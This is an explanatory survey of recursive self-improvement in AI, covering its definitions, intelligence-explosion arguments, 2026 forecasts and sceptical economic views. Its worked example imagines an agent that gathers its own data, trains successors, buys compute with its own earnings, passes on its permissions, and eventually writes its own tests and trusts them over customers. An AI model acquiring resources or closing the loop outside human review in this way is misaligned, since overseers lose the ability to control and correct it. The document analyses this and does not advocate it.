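# Recursive self-improvement: an AI that gathers its own data, trains itself and acquires its own computing power

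## What recursive self-improvement means and which case fits it best

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the resulting system is better at making the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and could design machines better than itself.

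The idea remained theoretical for half a century, until AI companies began using their own models to write the software and run the experiments that lead to the next models. In May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. People at Anthropic still choose the problems and judge the results, and no developer has publicly shown a system that works entirely without people. Such a system would have to gather its own data, train its own successor and obtain the computing power for both.

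### Parameters, training, data, compute and agents

The leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is essentially a very long calculation, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it, often many billions of them. These numbers determine what the network does, such as which piece of text a language model predicts next. Programmers don't write them in, and researchers can explain only fragments of what they do.

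Training sets the network's parameters. A training program shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Developers often then use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts a task many times and the program adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

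Data are what the network learns from, such as books, web pages, code and images. An attempt at a programming task, paired with the result of an automatic test, is also data, and a model can produce that kind itself. A verifier is anything that checks an attempt and gives such a result, whether a test suite, a proof checker or another model.

Compute is computing power, measured in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. Developers use it to train models, run experiments and operate finished models. They can get further by buying more chips or by improving algorithmic efficiency, which means finding methods that need fewer chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) takes a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency a year as a conservative figure. At that rate, a result that needed 900 chips one year would need about 300 the next.

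A model on its own produces an output and stops. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act, see the result and act again until it meets a stopping condition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines the term in roughly this way. The surrounding code, prompts, tools and stored notes are called scaffolding. An agent can edit its scaffolding the way a person edits a document, but changing its parameters normally takes a training run.

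### One turn of the loop

Take an imagined agent that repairs software for paying customers. It keeps what it earns and can spend it.

The turn starts when the agent goes through its record of failed jobs, finds that it does badly on faults that appear only after a program has run for many hours, and chooses to fix this weakness. In real AI development, people mostly make that choice. Anthropic says its staff have an advantage for now in research taste and judgement, such as picking problems worth working on, spotting results that can't be relied on and knowing when to give up on an approach.

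Next the agent needs data. It writes several thousand small programs, plants a slow-acting fault in each, tries to repair them, and keeps the attempts that pass an automatic test. It may add failures from customers' machines, if the customers allow it. The agent controls both what goes into the collection and the rule for what counts as correct. Generated practice of this sort already plays a major part in training language models, as Genewein and colleagues note, but people plan that training.

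The AI then copies its own parameters, trains the copy on the new data, monitors the run and restarts it after a crash. Much of this work no longer needs a human expert. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user and with a single prompt, to train a language model from scratch. The AI trained a small one with no further help, and when Conitzer asked for a better version, it tried a range of changes, apparently with some success. The small model was far less capable than the AI that made it, which is unsurprising given how little compute an ordinary user gets. The episode is evidence that an AI can carry out the steps of training a model, but not that it can produce one better than itself.

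The agent now compares its own performance with the copy's on faults that neither has trained on. It also retests both on a sample of old jobs, in case the copy has become worse at something else. A flawed test would let a worse successor through, and later versions would inherit its defects. Chen and colleagues found that in most published systems scoring is automatic, while people audit the outcome and decide whether to use the new version.

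Practice problems, training and tests all use compute. The agent uses its earnings to rent compute from a cloud company and decides how much to spend on each. At AI companies, people set the budgets and sign the contracts.

Finally, the agent passes its customer accounts, stored notes and permissions to the new version and stops taking jobs. The new version opens the record of failures and starts the process again. Today, company staff decide when one model replaces another and what the replacement may access.

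Whether the improvement is recursive depends on which weakness the agent chooses to fix. A training run is itself a program that goes on for days and sometimes fails late, so a successor that handles such faults better will waste fewer chip-hours on its own next run. If the agent had practised translating poetry instead, it would have become a better system but no better at improving itself, unless customers paid for the translations and the agent could buy more chips with the money. Almost any useful skill can contribute to the next round in this way if it earns money.

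*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and his co-authors that treats these two routes as separate feedback loops. In the technological loop, innovations in one field speed up innovation in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more of the resources that produce growth. The imagined agent would control both loops itself.

### Six uses of one phrase

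Most people who talk about RSI mean either much less than this or something rather different. Cunningham's collection of definitions covers 28 publications, from Good to June 2026. Most of the terms in it appear only once. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that later writers adopted, but they have not all used it to mean the same thing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). In a 2007 chapter he described a "seed AI", a system designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Such a program could read and rewrite its own workings. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points to Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, in which an AI improves itself by changing the algorithm it is running on. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety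 community debates, similarly defines RSI as making improvements to one's own ability to make self-improvements. By that definition, no human progress so far counts as RSI, because people have accumulated knowledge and tools but still make discoveries with the same brain *Homo sapiens* started with.

By 2014 the emphasis had begun to shift from an AI rewriting itself to an AI building a new version. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of an early AI that designs an improved version of itself. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the Anthropic essay, go further and define RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Their definition doesn't require the AI to understand its own parameters.

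Clark, a co-founder of the company, also uses the phrase for something that needs no such autonomy. His newsletter, *Import AI 460* (2026), separates a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding increase in the productivity of AI laboratories. He thinks the prosaic version has started at Anthropic and points to an eightfold rise in the code merged there, though the company's own essay says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain. His plainer test for the maximalist version, given to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is whether a system told to make a better version of itself does so on its own.

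The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term even more loosely, filing posts under RSI when AI systems help train their successors. That would cover any laboratory whose engineers use a coding assistant. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind also start from a broad definition, in which AI helps with its own research and development, leading to better AI that helps even more. The routes they count are better code and designs, better data passed from one generation to the next, and specialisation among groups of agents. Weak loops of this kind, with people still involved, are arguably running already.

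The borderline cases cause trouble in practice. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that was to list conditions under which starting RSI would make sense, and its members soon found that they had to agree on what counted as RSI. Was it RSI if people were still needed for some steps, as they were at the time? What if the AI did everything except supply the hardware, or everything except approve its own proposals?

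Some writers on AI safety sort uses of the term "recursive self-improvement" by what the system changes. It may improve its scaffolding while its parameters stay fixed, which is quick and takes few resources. It may improve the research that produces the next model, which is slower and depends on compute, experiments and testing. Or it may deliberately change the inside of a model, based on an understanding of how the model works. This last case comes closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind, but nobody yet knows how to do it at any significant scale.

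### Placing them on two axes

Chen and colleagues sorted the methods more systematically, classifying 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour while in use (including its scaffolding), its parameters through training, the evaluator that decides what counts as better, or the process of AI research itself. The second is how closed the loop is. A person may review each change, an automatic signal may do the scoring while people audit the results, or the system may generate, check and apply its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers use the second arrangement. The collection is a sample and excludes work that companies do not publish, so the most advanced work may well be missing.

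The table places the main uses on these axes and adds a column for the imagined software-repairing agent.

| Use of the phrase | What improves | How closed the loop is | Does the imagined agent fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps train its successors (Willison) | Any part | People may do most of the work | Yes, easily |
| "Prosaic" RSI (Clark) | A laboratory's research process | People direct and review | It goes beyond this |
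| Scaffolding-level change | Behaviour in use | Anything from human review to none | Yes, if it also edits its own tools |
| An AI designs and develops its successor (Anthropic) | The research process and the successor's parameters | Closed | Yes |
| Improving the ability to self-improve (LessWrong wiki) | The means of improvement | Left open | Yes, when a gain helps the next round |
| A program rewrites the algorithm it runs on (Yudkowsky, as Lermen reads him) | The running system, from inside | Closed | Only in part |

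The closure axis concerns only who checks an improvement, so a loop can count as closed even if people chose its goal and paid for its chips. The survey's best example is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks. It proposed changes, launched runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. But people had set its objective and the range of options it could try, so it does not meet the stricter definition of a closed loop, in which no step needs a human decision or human work.

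The survey also distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended RSI, and this distinction is independent of the categories in the table. Bounded self-refinement means improvement against a fixed outside standard. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes the standard or the machinery of improvement, and nothing outside constrains it. The imagined agent can be either. As long as it judges each successor by whether customers' software works and customers keep paying, it has an outside standard, if a crude one. Once it starts writing its own tests and trusting them over the customers, its improvement becomes open-ended.

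### Why the self-training, resource-gathering agent is the clearest case

None of the definitions in Cunningham's collection specifically mentions such an agent. The argument that it is the clearest case is based on what the definitions require.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) require that the system being improved also does the improving. *MetaRSI / RSI2*, a September 2026 paper on self-improving systems, sets four conditions for inclusion in its census. A system must use evidence from its own runs to produce a change; the change must apply to its own data, scaffolding or parameters; the changed system must be the starting point of the next round; and the result must be measured on a named benchmark. Forty-five systems met these conditions, 31 of them working towards a target that a machine can check. The agent in this report meets the first three by design and needs only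 published benchmark scores to meet the fourth. It also fits the definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a 2026 survey in which RSI means that a system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications and uses the revised system for the next round.

The agent differs from a laboratory full of AI assistants because it controls its own data, training decisions and budget. When such a laboratory speeds up, the cause may be better models, but it may also be new staff, investment or chips, so an observer cannot easily tell how much of the progress resulted from earlier progress. If the agent's third version improves faster than its second, the cause is mostly what the second version did. A few definitions deliberately leave out the budget. The "software-only singularity" in Cunningham's list, for example, assumes a fixed stock of compute, so it does not account for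 an agent buying its own chips. Such an agent does fit the wider definitions.

The agent's control is still limited, because it rents chips that other people designed, made and supplied with electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as compatible with "autonomous recursive self-improvement", provided one states how much people are involved and where. That seems right, because a company that buys its steel still runs its own business, though its growth depends on how much steel others will sell it.

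### Is the successor the same "self"?

A sceptic can accept everything so far and still object to the word "self". If the agent trains a new network and then shuts down, it has built a different system rather than improved itself.

Lermen makes a version of this objection and thinks it matters in practice. A seed AI of the kind Yudkowsky describes understands how its own mind works, so it can enlarge its working memory if that is too small. To an automated researcher, a neural network is a black box, even when it is a copy of the researcher's own, so the researcher has to adjust data and settings and see what scores better, much as human researchers do. Lermen expects this process to give slower feedback than direct self-modification and to have more ways of going wrong. He also expects each generation to face the problem of passing on its goals, which might be easier for a system that understood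 how it encodes its preferences.

Salvaggio (2026) observes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that today's agents typically run as many instances of the same trained model, and that a closed loop tends to converge on its own habits, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Improvement requires a signal to learn from, and whether that signal comes from inside or outside depends on where one draws the boundary of the "self".

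The usual reply is that "self" describes the structure of the process. Genewein and colleagues use it only to mean that the process refers back to itself, and say that "recursive auto-improvement" would do as well. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and treats AI research as a whole as the improving system, including the models, the training and testing pipeline and even the human researchers.

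The structural reply works, but the boundary of the "self" can be drawn so widely that the word means nothing. If it includes an entire company, any firm that reinvests its profits in better tools is a self-improving system. If it includes only a single set of parameters, even a successful training run produces a different system. The self-training agent is a useful case because it has a fairly natural boundary, which contains one decision-making system with its records, money and current model. When the agent continues training a copy of its own parameters, much of the old network carries over along with the records, resources and role. Only those last three carry over when it trains a successor from scratch. That is enough for a question about capability, which depends on whether the system now in charge can do more than the one before. It may not be enough for a question about goals, where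 Lermen's objection still applies.

### Ordinary learning and intelligence explosions

A spam filter learns as people mark messages, but nothing it learns about spam helps it learn faster, so its improvement isn't recursive. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is harder to classify. It learned from games against itself, and stronger play produced better games to learn from, which is why Genewein and colleagues use it to illustrate improvement through data, but its basic design stayed the same.

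*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) describes a scale that helps classify such cases, proposed by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in 2015. The lowest level is self-modification, as in a computer virus that rewrites its code without getting better at anything. Weak RSI raises performance within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the system's ability to improve. AlphaZero seems to belong with the weak kind, as would the software-repairing agent if it used the same training recipe on every turn. The agent would reach strong RSI only if a version found a better way to choose data, train or test, and its successors used it. The paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached strong RSI.

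Even strong RSI does not necessarily lead to what Good called an "intelligence explosion", a runaway rise that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers identified a further premise that this conclusion needs. The premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Someone may accept that strong RSI is possible and still reject that premise. Conitzer allows that the process might fizzle out after producing somewhat better AI, and Genewein and colleagues add that the resources needed to keep it going might grow beyond what is available.

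A loop can be recursive and still produce only limited gains. Suppose the agent's first turn through the loop adds 10 points to its score on a fixed scale. Each successor is a better researcher than the last, but the remaining problems are harder, so every turn adds half as much as the one before, which means 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25. The agent can continue forever without human involvement, and its total gain will never reach 20 points. If instead every turn adds 10% more than the one before, the total gain passes 20 points on the second turn and grows without limit.

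## The view that the loop will close and run away

People who hold this view expect AI systems to take over all the work of building their successors, and each successor to speed up that work so much that progress keeps accelerating. Several of them now think this could begin in 2027. The reasoning goes back to I. J. Good and is much older than the evidence.

### Good's argument in steps

Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* has four steps:

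1. People will build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 3 is fairly safe. People designed the original machine, so a much better designer could presumably improve on it. The argument depends mainly on step 4, which needs that improvement to happen again and again. Good treated the repetition as obvious, although the next machine might be only slightly better and the one after that might take a century.

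He was too optimistic about when step 1 would happen, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes his forecast that people would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century.

### Chalmers's missing premise

Chalmers's 2010 version, which Cunningham quotes, distinguishes AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, from AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argued that there will be AI+, and that if there is, there will be AI++. The proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, supports the step from AI+ to AI++.

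Suppose a system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If design ability keeps pace with intelligence, the successor can do the same, and so can every system after it. After 25 generations, the system would be nearly 11 times as intelligent as the original, and after 50, 117 times. If design ability lags behind intelligence, the gains shrink with each generation and intelligence may level off.

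This arithmetic assumes a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something, and nobody has agreed on one. It also counts generations rather than years. Twenty-five generations take about six months if each lasts a week, but 25 years if each lasts a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this generation time as a neglected part of the problem. Growth can head for infinity at a definite date only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero, but it can be faster than exponential without that.

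### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on returns

In most fields, research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so an AI's design ability might not keep up. Yudkowsky replied in his 2008 posts that human progress has left the brain much as it was, whereas an AI that improves itself also improves whatever is making the improvements. He considered this a difference in kind from ordinary progress. He expected such a process either to fade out quickly or to take off, because steady progress at a speed people could follow would require returns within a narrow range.

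In 2013 Yudkowsky called the quantity at issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI spends thinking time on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the returns are the extra or better thinking time it then has to spend. He took some of his evidence from evolution. The evolution of modern humans from *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as the evolution of *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*. That is a fair point against very steep diminishing returns, but it comes from one lineage, and the evolution of brains is very different from the training of neural networks.

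Bostrom expressed the question as a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, or roughly how much effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence.

Suppose people supply 10 units of effort a month, and raising an AI's score by one point takes 5 units. Working alone, they add 2 points a month. Now suppose the AI also contributes effort each month equal to a tenth of its score. The table compares a case where a point always takes 5 units with one where the effort needed per point doubles whenever the score doubles.

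| AI's score | Monthly effort, people + AI | Points gained a month, constant recalcitrance | Points gained a month, rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 200 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 6 | 3 |
| 400 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 800 | 10 + 80 = 90 | 18 | 2.25 |

Bostrom used "crossover" for the point beyond which the system's own effort drives most of its improvement. In this example, it comes at a score of 100. If recalcitrance stays constant, progress then keeps getting faster. If recalcitrance rises, the AI ends up doing almost nine-tenths of the work, yet progress is hardly faster than when people worked alone. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low around the human level, partly because a new system could immediately use the world's existing chips and written knowledge.

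### From one program to a workforce of copies

I. J. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom made their arguments before large language models, whose internal workings nobody can yet redesign. The modern version of the argument doesn't require a program that edits its own workings.

The argument begins with a network that can do an AI researcher's job. Training such a network is expensive, but afterwards its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, at all hours and faster than a person thinks. The copies look for better data and training methods, run experiments and keep what works. The result may be a more capable successor, or one that needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more copies. Either way, the copies can do more research in the next round. The software-repairing agent from the previous section could do this too, on rented chips.

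Cunningham quotes a 2025 definition in which Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden imagine AI that replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply research labour by 900, giving a company with 1,000 researchers the equivalent of 900,000. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, predicts that the effective workforces of leading AI laboratories will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, almost all of them AI. Progress would speed up by a smaller factor, because researchers also need compute for their experiments.

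Genewein and colleagues describe how such a process could produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the last instead of the same time, as in exponential growth. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next might take 6 and the one after that 3, so that infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. They trace the use of this idea for self-improving AI to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. They point out that growth in finite systems normally slows long before it reaches infinity, and that nobody knows when this would happen in automated AI research.

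### AI 2027 and its dates

The best-known account of how this might happen is a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through a series of milestones:

- A superhuman coder does any programming task that the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the best human AI researcher, and is cheap enough to run in many copies.
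- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human AI researchers.
- Artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to reaching superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year when they published in April 2025, though their median dates were somewhat later.

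In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The best score on a standard programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%, although OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. At that pace, the climb to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

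Their forecasts were already moving earlier. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that an AI company would value more than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came in November, when METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

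The scenario has held up better than early critics might have expected, but its record so far is a weak basis for predicting precise dates. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The team doesn't yet know why the model was wrong. Several of its new forecasts also depend on METR's estimate, so the rough agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

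### Who holds the view in 2026

Fewer researchers used to hold this view. In a 2017 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 29% thought it likely that the intelligence explosion argument was broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely. Some prominent writers on AI have since moved towards this view, several in the past few months.

Jack Clark put the chance that a leading model can train its successor without human help at about 60% by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. His case, made in May in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), is that most AI research is unglamorous engineering, in which researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. AI is increasingly able to do such work. In 2022 it could complete, about half the time, programming tasks that would take a skilled person around 30 seconds, and by 2026 it could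 do the same for tasks that would take around 12 hours. Clark didn't think AI could yet invent radically new ideas, so he gave 2027 a much lower figure. If no such model exists by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He had thought this was most of a decade away, but changed his mind during the autumn because of AI's progress in mathematics. AI went from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

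The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that AI was proving theorems without showing much ability to ask important questions or open new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model better. An AI can try many recipes and measure the results.

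One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a good measure is most of the work. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that a real advance in learning methods usually shows up on many measures at once. His reply is stronger for text prediction, which researchers have used as a measure for years, than for broader abilities. A model can learn to do well on a particular test without becoming more capable in general. Proofs avoid this problem because their correctness doesn't depend on what the system was optimized for.

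Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was less surprised by the METR report than many others. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he reads the report as showing no clear bottleneck and says a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. His own forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) is more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, because small differences in acceleration can shift the date a lot.

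Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind these changes of mind. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the METR report shortly before selling shares to the public, and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Mowshowitz may be right to infer from METR's remarks about the redacted material that the full case is stronger than the public one, but readers can't verify this.

### Full automation without a runaway

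Clark's 60% is a forecast about automation. It would come true if a model trained its successor without help, even if the successor were only slightly better and the next one took just as long. Clark hasn't given a probability for a runaway, but he does expect more than automation. He told Axios that the trend would, if anything, accelerate further, and he wrote in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) that the "singularity" is in its early stages.

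According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but says that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo treats automation and runaway as separate predictions. He thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not, and that if it happens, progress would more likely than not accelerate a great deal. He gives a more than 50% chance of a runaway within three years from better software on a fixed stock of chips, while the other guest, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, gives it 10–20%.

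| Forecaster | Full automation of AI research | A runaway afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | About 60% by the end of 2028 | Expects acceleration, gives no probability |
| Kokotajlo | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | More likely than not |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months | Expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 |
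| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Expects superintelligence to follow quickly |

### What would have to be true

The view needs all of the following claims, so it can be no more probable than the weakest of them.

1. AI can do every part of AI research, including choosing problems and judging results. A company could test this by taking people off a research programme and seeing whether it continues at least as fast. Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham quotes, uses "adequacy" for the point where AI can barely keep a field going alone, and "supremacy" for the point where removing people would raise output.

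2. The scores that AI researchers try to raise reflect general ability. If so, a successor that does better on them should also do better at unfamiliar work that played no part in its development.

3. More AI researchers produce faster progress even when compute for experiments is scarce. A laboratory could double the number of AI researchers, leave the experimental budget unchanged and measure the difference. If progress barely changes, the loop can run away only if the AI also obtains more chips.

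4. Improvements don't get harder faster than the AI gets better at finding them. With human labour and chips fixed, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency should then take less time than the one before.

5. The acceleration lasts through many doublings. A burst that ended after two or three would produce better AI, but nothing like the machines Good had in mind.

6. Developers and governments let it continue. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause long enough to delay the next model would remove one of its conditions.

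## The views that the loop will stay slow or incomplete

People who doubt a runaway hold two different positions. One group accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but expects friction to prevent a runaway. The other thinks a closed loop is the wrong picture of how intelligence grows. The first position is a forecast about speed, so a few more years of measurements could refute it. The second could still be right after a decade of very fast progress, provided most of that progress came from data, people and equipment outside the loop.

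### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March 2026 in his AI newsletter Interconnects, that runaway self-improvement requires models to keep improving their successors, each successor to bring a bigger gain than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency as it runs. He expects AI to become central to building AI, but he thinks friction undermines all three conditions. He expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight.

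Agents are already good at improving a single number, such as how well a small model predicts text. A leading model has to do well on many things, and better text prediction doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, but says it never changed his job.

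Lambert also expects each extra agent to add less. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions, so the intuition of the best researchers and the time to run experiments remain scarce. Money is a smaller obstacle. Today's automated improvements use less than $1 million of resources a day, and Lambert doubts that companies will give an AI billions of dollars' worth of compute for its own experiments.

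Patel responded to a similar complaint by arguing that a real advance shows up on many measures at once, which answers part of the first point. On the second point, people who expect runaway self-improvement think AI will also take over choosing the tasks. Lambert thinks models will then run short of good ideas too. This is possible, but it is hard to establish from the experience of people managing agents.

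The evidence since March has gone somewhat against Lambert. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) takes METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled as a sign that a crude form of recursive improvement is already happening. But Lambert predicted a big step in 2026, and one doubling is compatible with his view. A second doubling that took less time than the first, without a matching rise in compute, would be much harder for him to explain.

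### Jones's weak links

The economist Charles Jones similarly argues that production across the whole economy is a chain of tasks, and that the tasks that improve slowly hold back the rest. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he points out that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. An earlier version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation. A computer does it almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

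Jones and Tonetti (2026) built this idea into a model of US growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that the model puts output 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, compared with a US average of roughly 2% over 150 years. A critic who heard Jones speak expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine (Bayesian Investor, *weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026).

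Jones therefore allows for a large acceleration, but he claims the big gains have to wait until AI has automated nearly all the weak links. It is less clear how far this applies to AI research, which needs fewer kinds of work than a whole economy. The main weak links in AI research are chips and judgement about what to try, so if AI can supply the judgement, chips are the only one left.

Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring some of its dangers sooner. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before AI could run an economy.

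### Erdil and Barnett on broad automation

In their 2025 article for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that it is a mistake to expect rapid growth to come mainly from automated research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute only a fifth of that to research and development, compared with about half to investment in capital such as equipment and buildings. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so they conclude that an AI that could do ordinary jobs would add far more value than one that only did research.

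A runaway in AI research on a fixed stock of chips might be an exception. Erdil and Barnett would consider it about as likely as not if research effort were the only input, but researchers also need compute for experiments. They calculate that if extra effort can make up for scarce compute only as well as labour and capital replace each other in US manufacturing, the process would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of how well effort can replace compute in AI research.

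Two of their supporting arguments look weaker now. They wrote that automating much of the programming in research had brought only marginal benefits, but METR's estimate contradicts this, at least for one company. They also argued that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs. Their evidence was that only six of a medical scientist's 14 typical tasks need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Unlike medical scientists, who handle tissue samples and toxic materials, AI researchers mostly work on computers, so AI could plausibly replace them earlier.

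Erdil and Barnett think growth might reach ten times today's rate or more in the long run. They describe a "general automation explosion", in which AI does more and more kinds of work, and the economy grows and invests in more AI. The software-repairing agent could take part by earning money and renting chips, even if it never found a better way to train.

### Christiano and Hanson on how sudden the change would be

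Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, expects acceleration to be continuous. In a 2018 essay he made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even what he calls a "slow takeoff" would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at AI research, someone will build one that is slightly worse, and companies will already be using it.

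Yudkowsky's standard reply is that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies work hard to make every model useful. So far, as he expected, AI has become useful in research well before it could take over. But world output has not come close to doubling in four years. If a runaway began in 2027 and quickly transformed the economy, his test would not be met.

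In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one project could leave everyone else behind. Hanson doubted it, though he thought machine minds might eventually make the world economy double in months or even weeks. He saw intelligence as mostly a large stock of particular knowledge and skills, which many people and firms build up and copy from each other. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into design to matter more.

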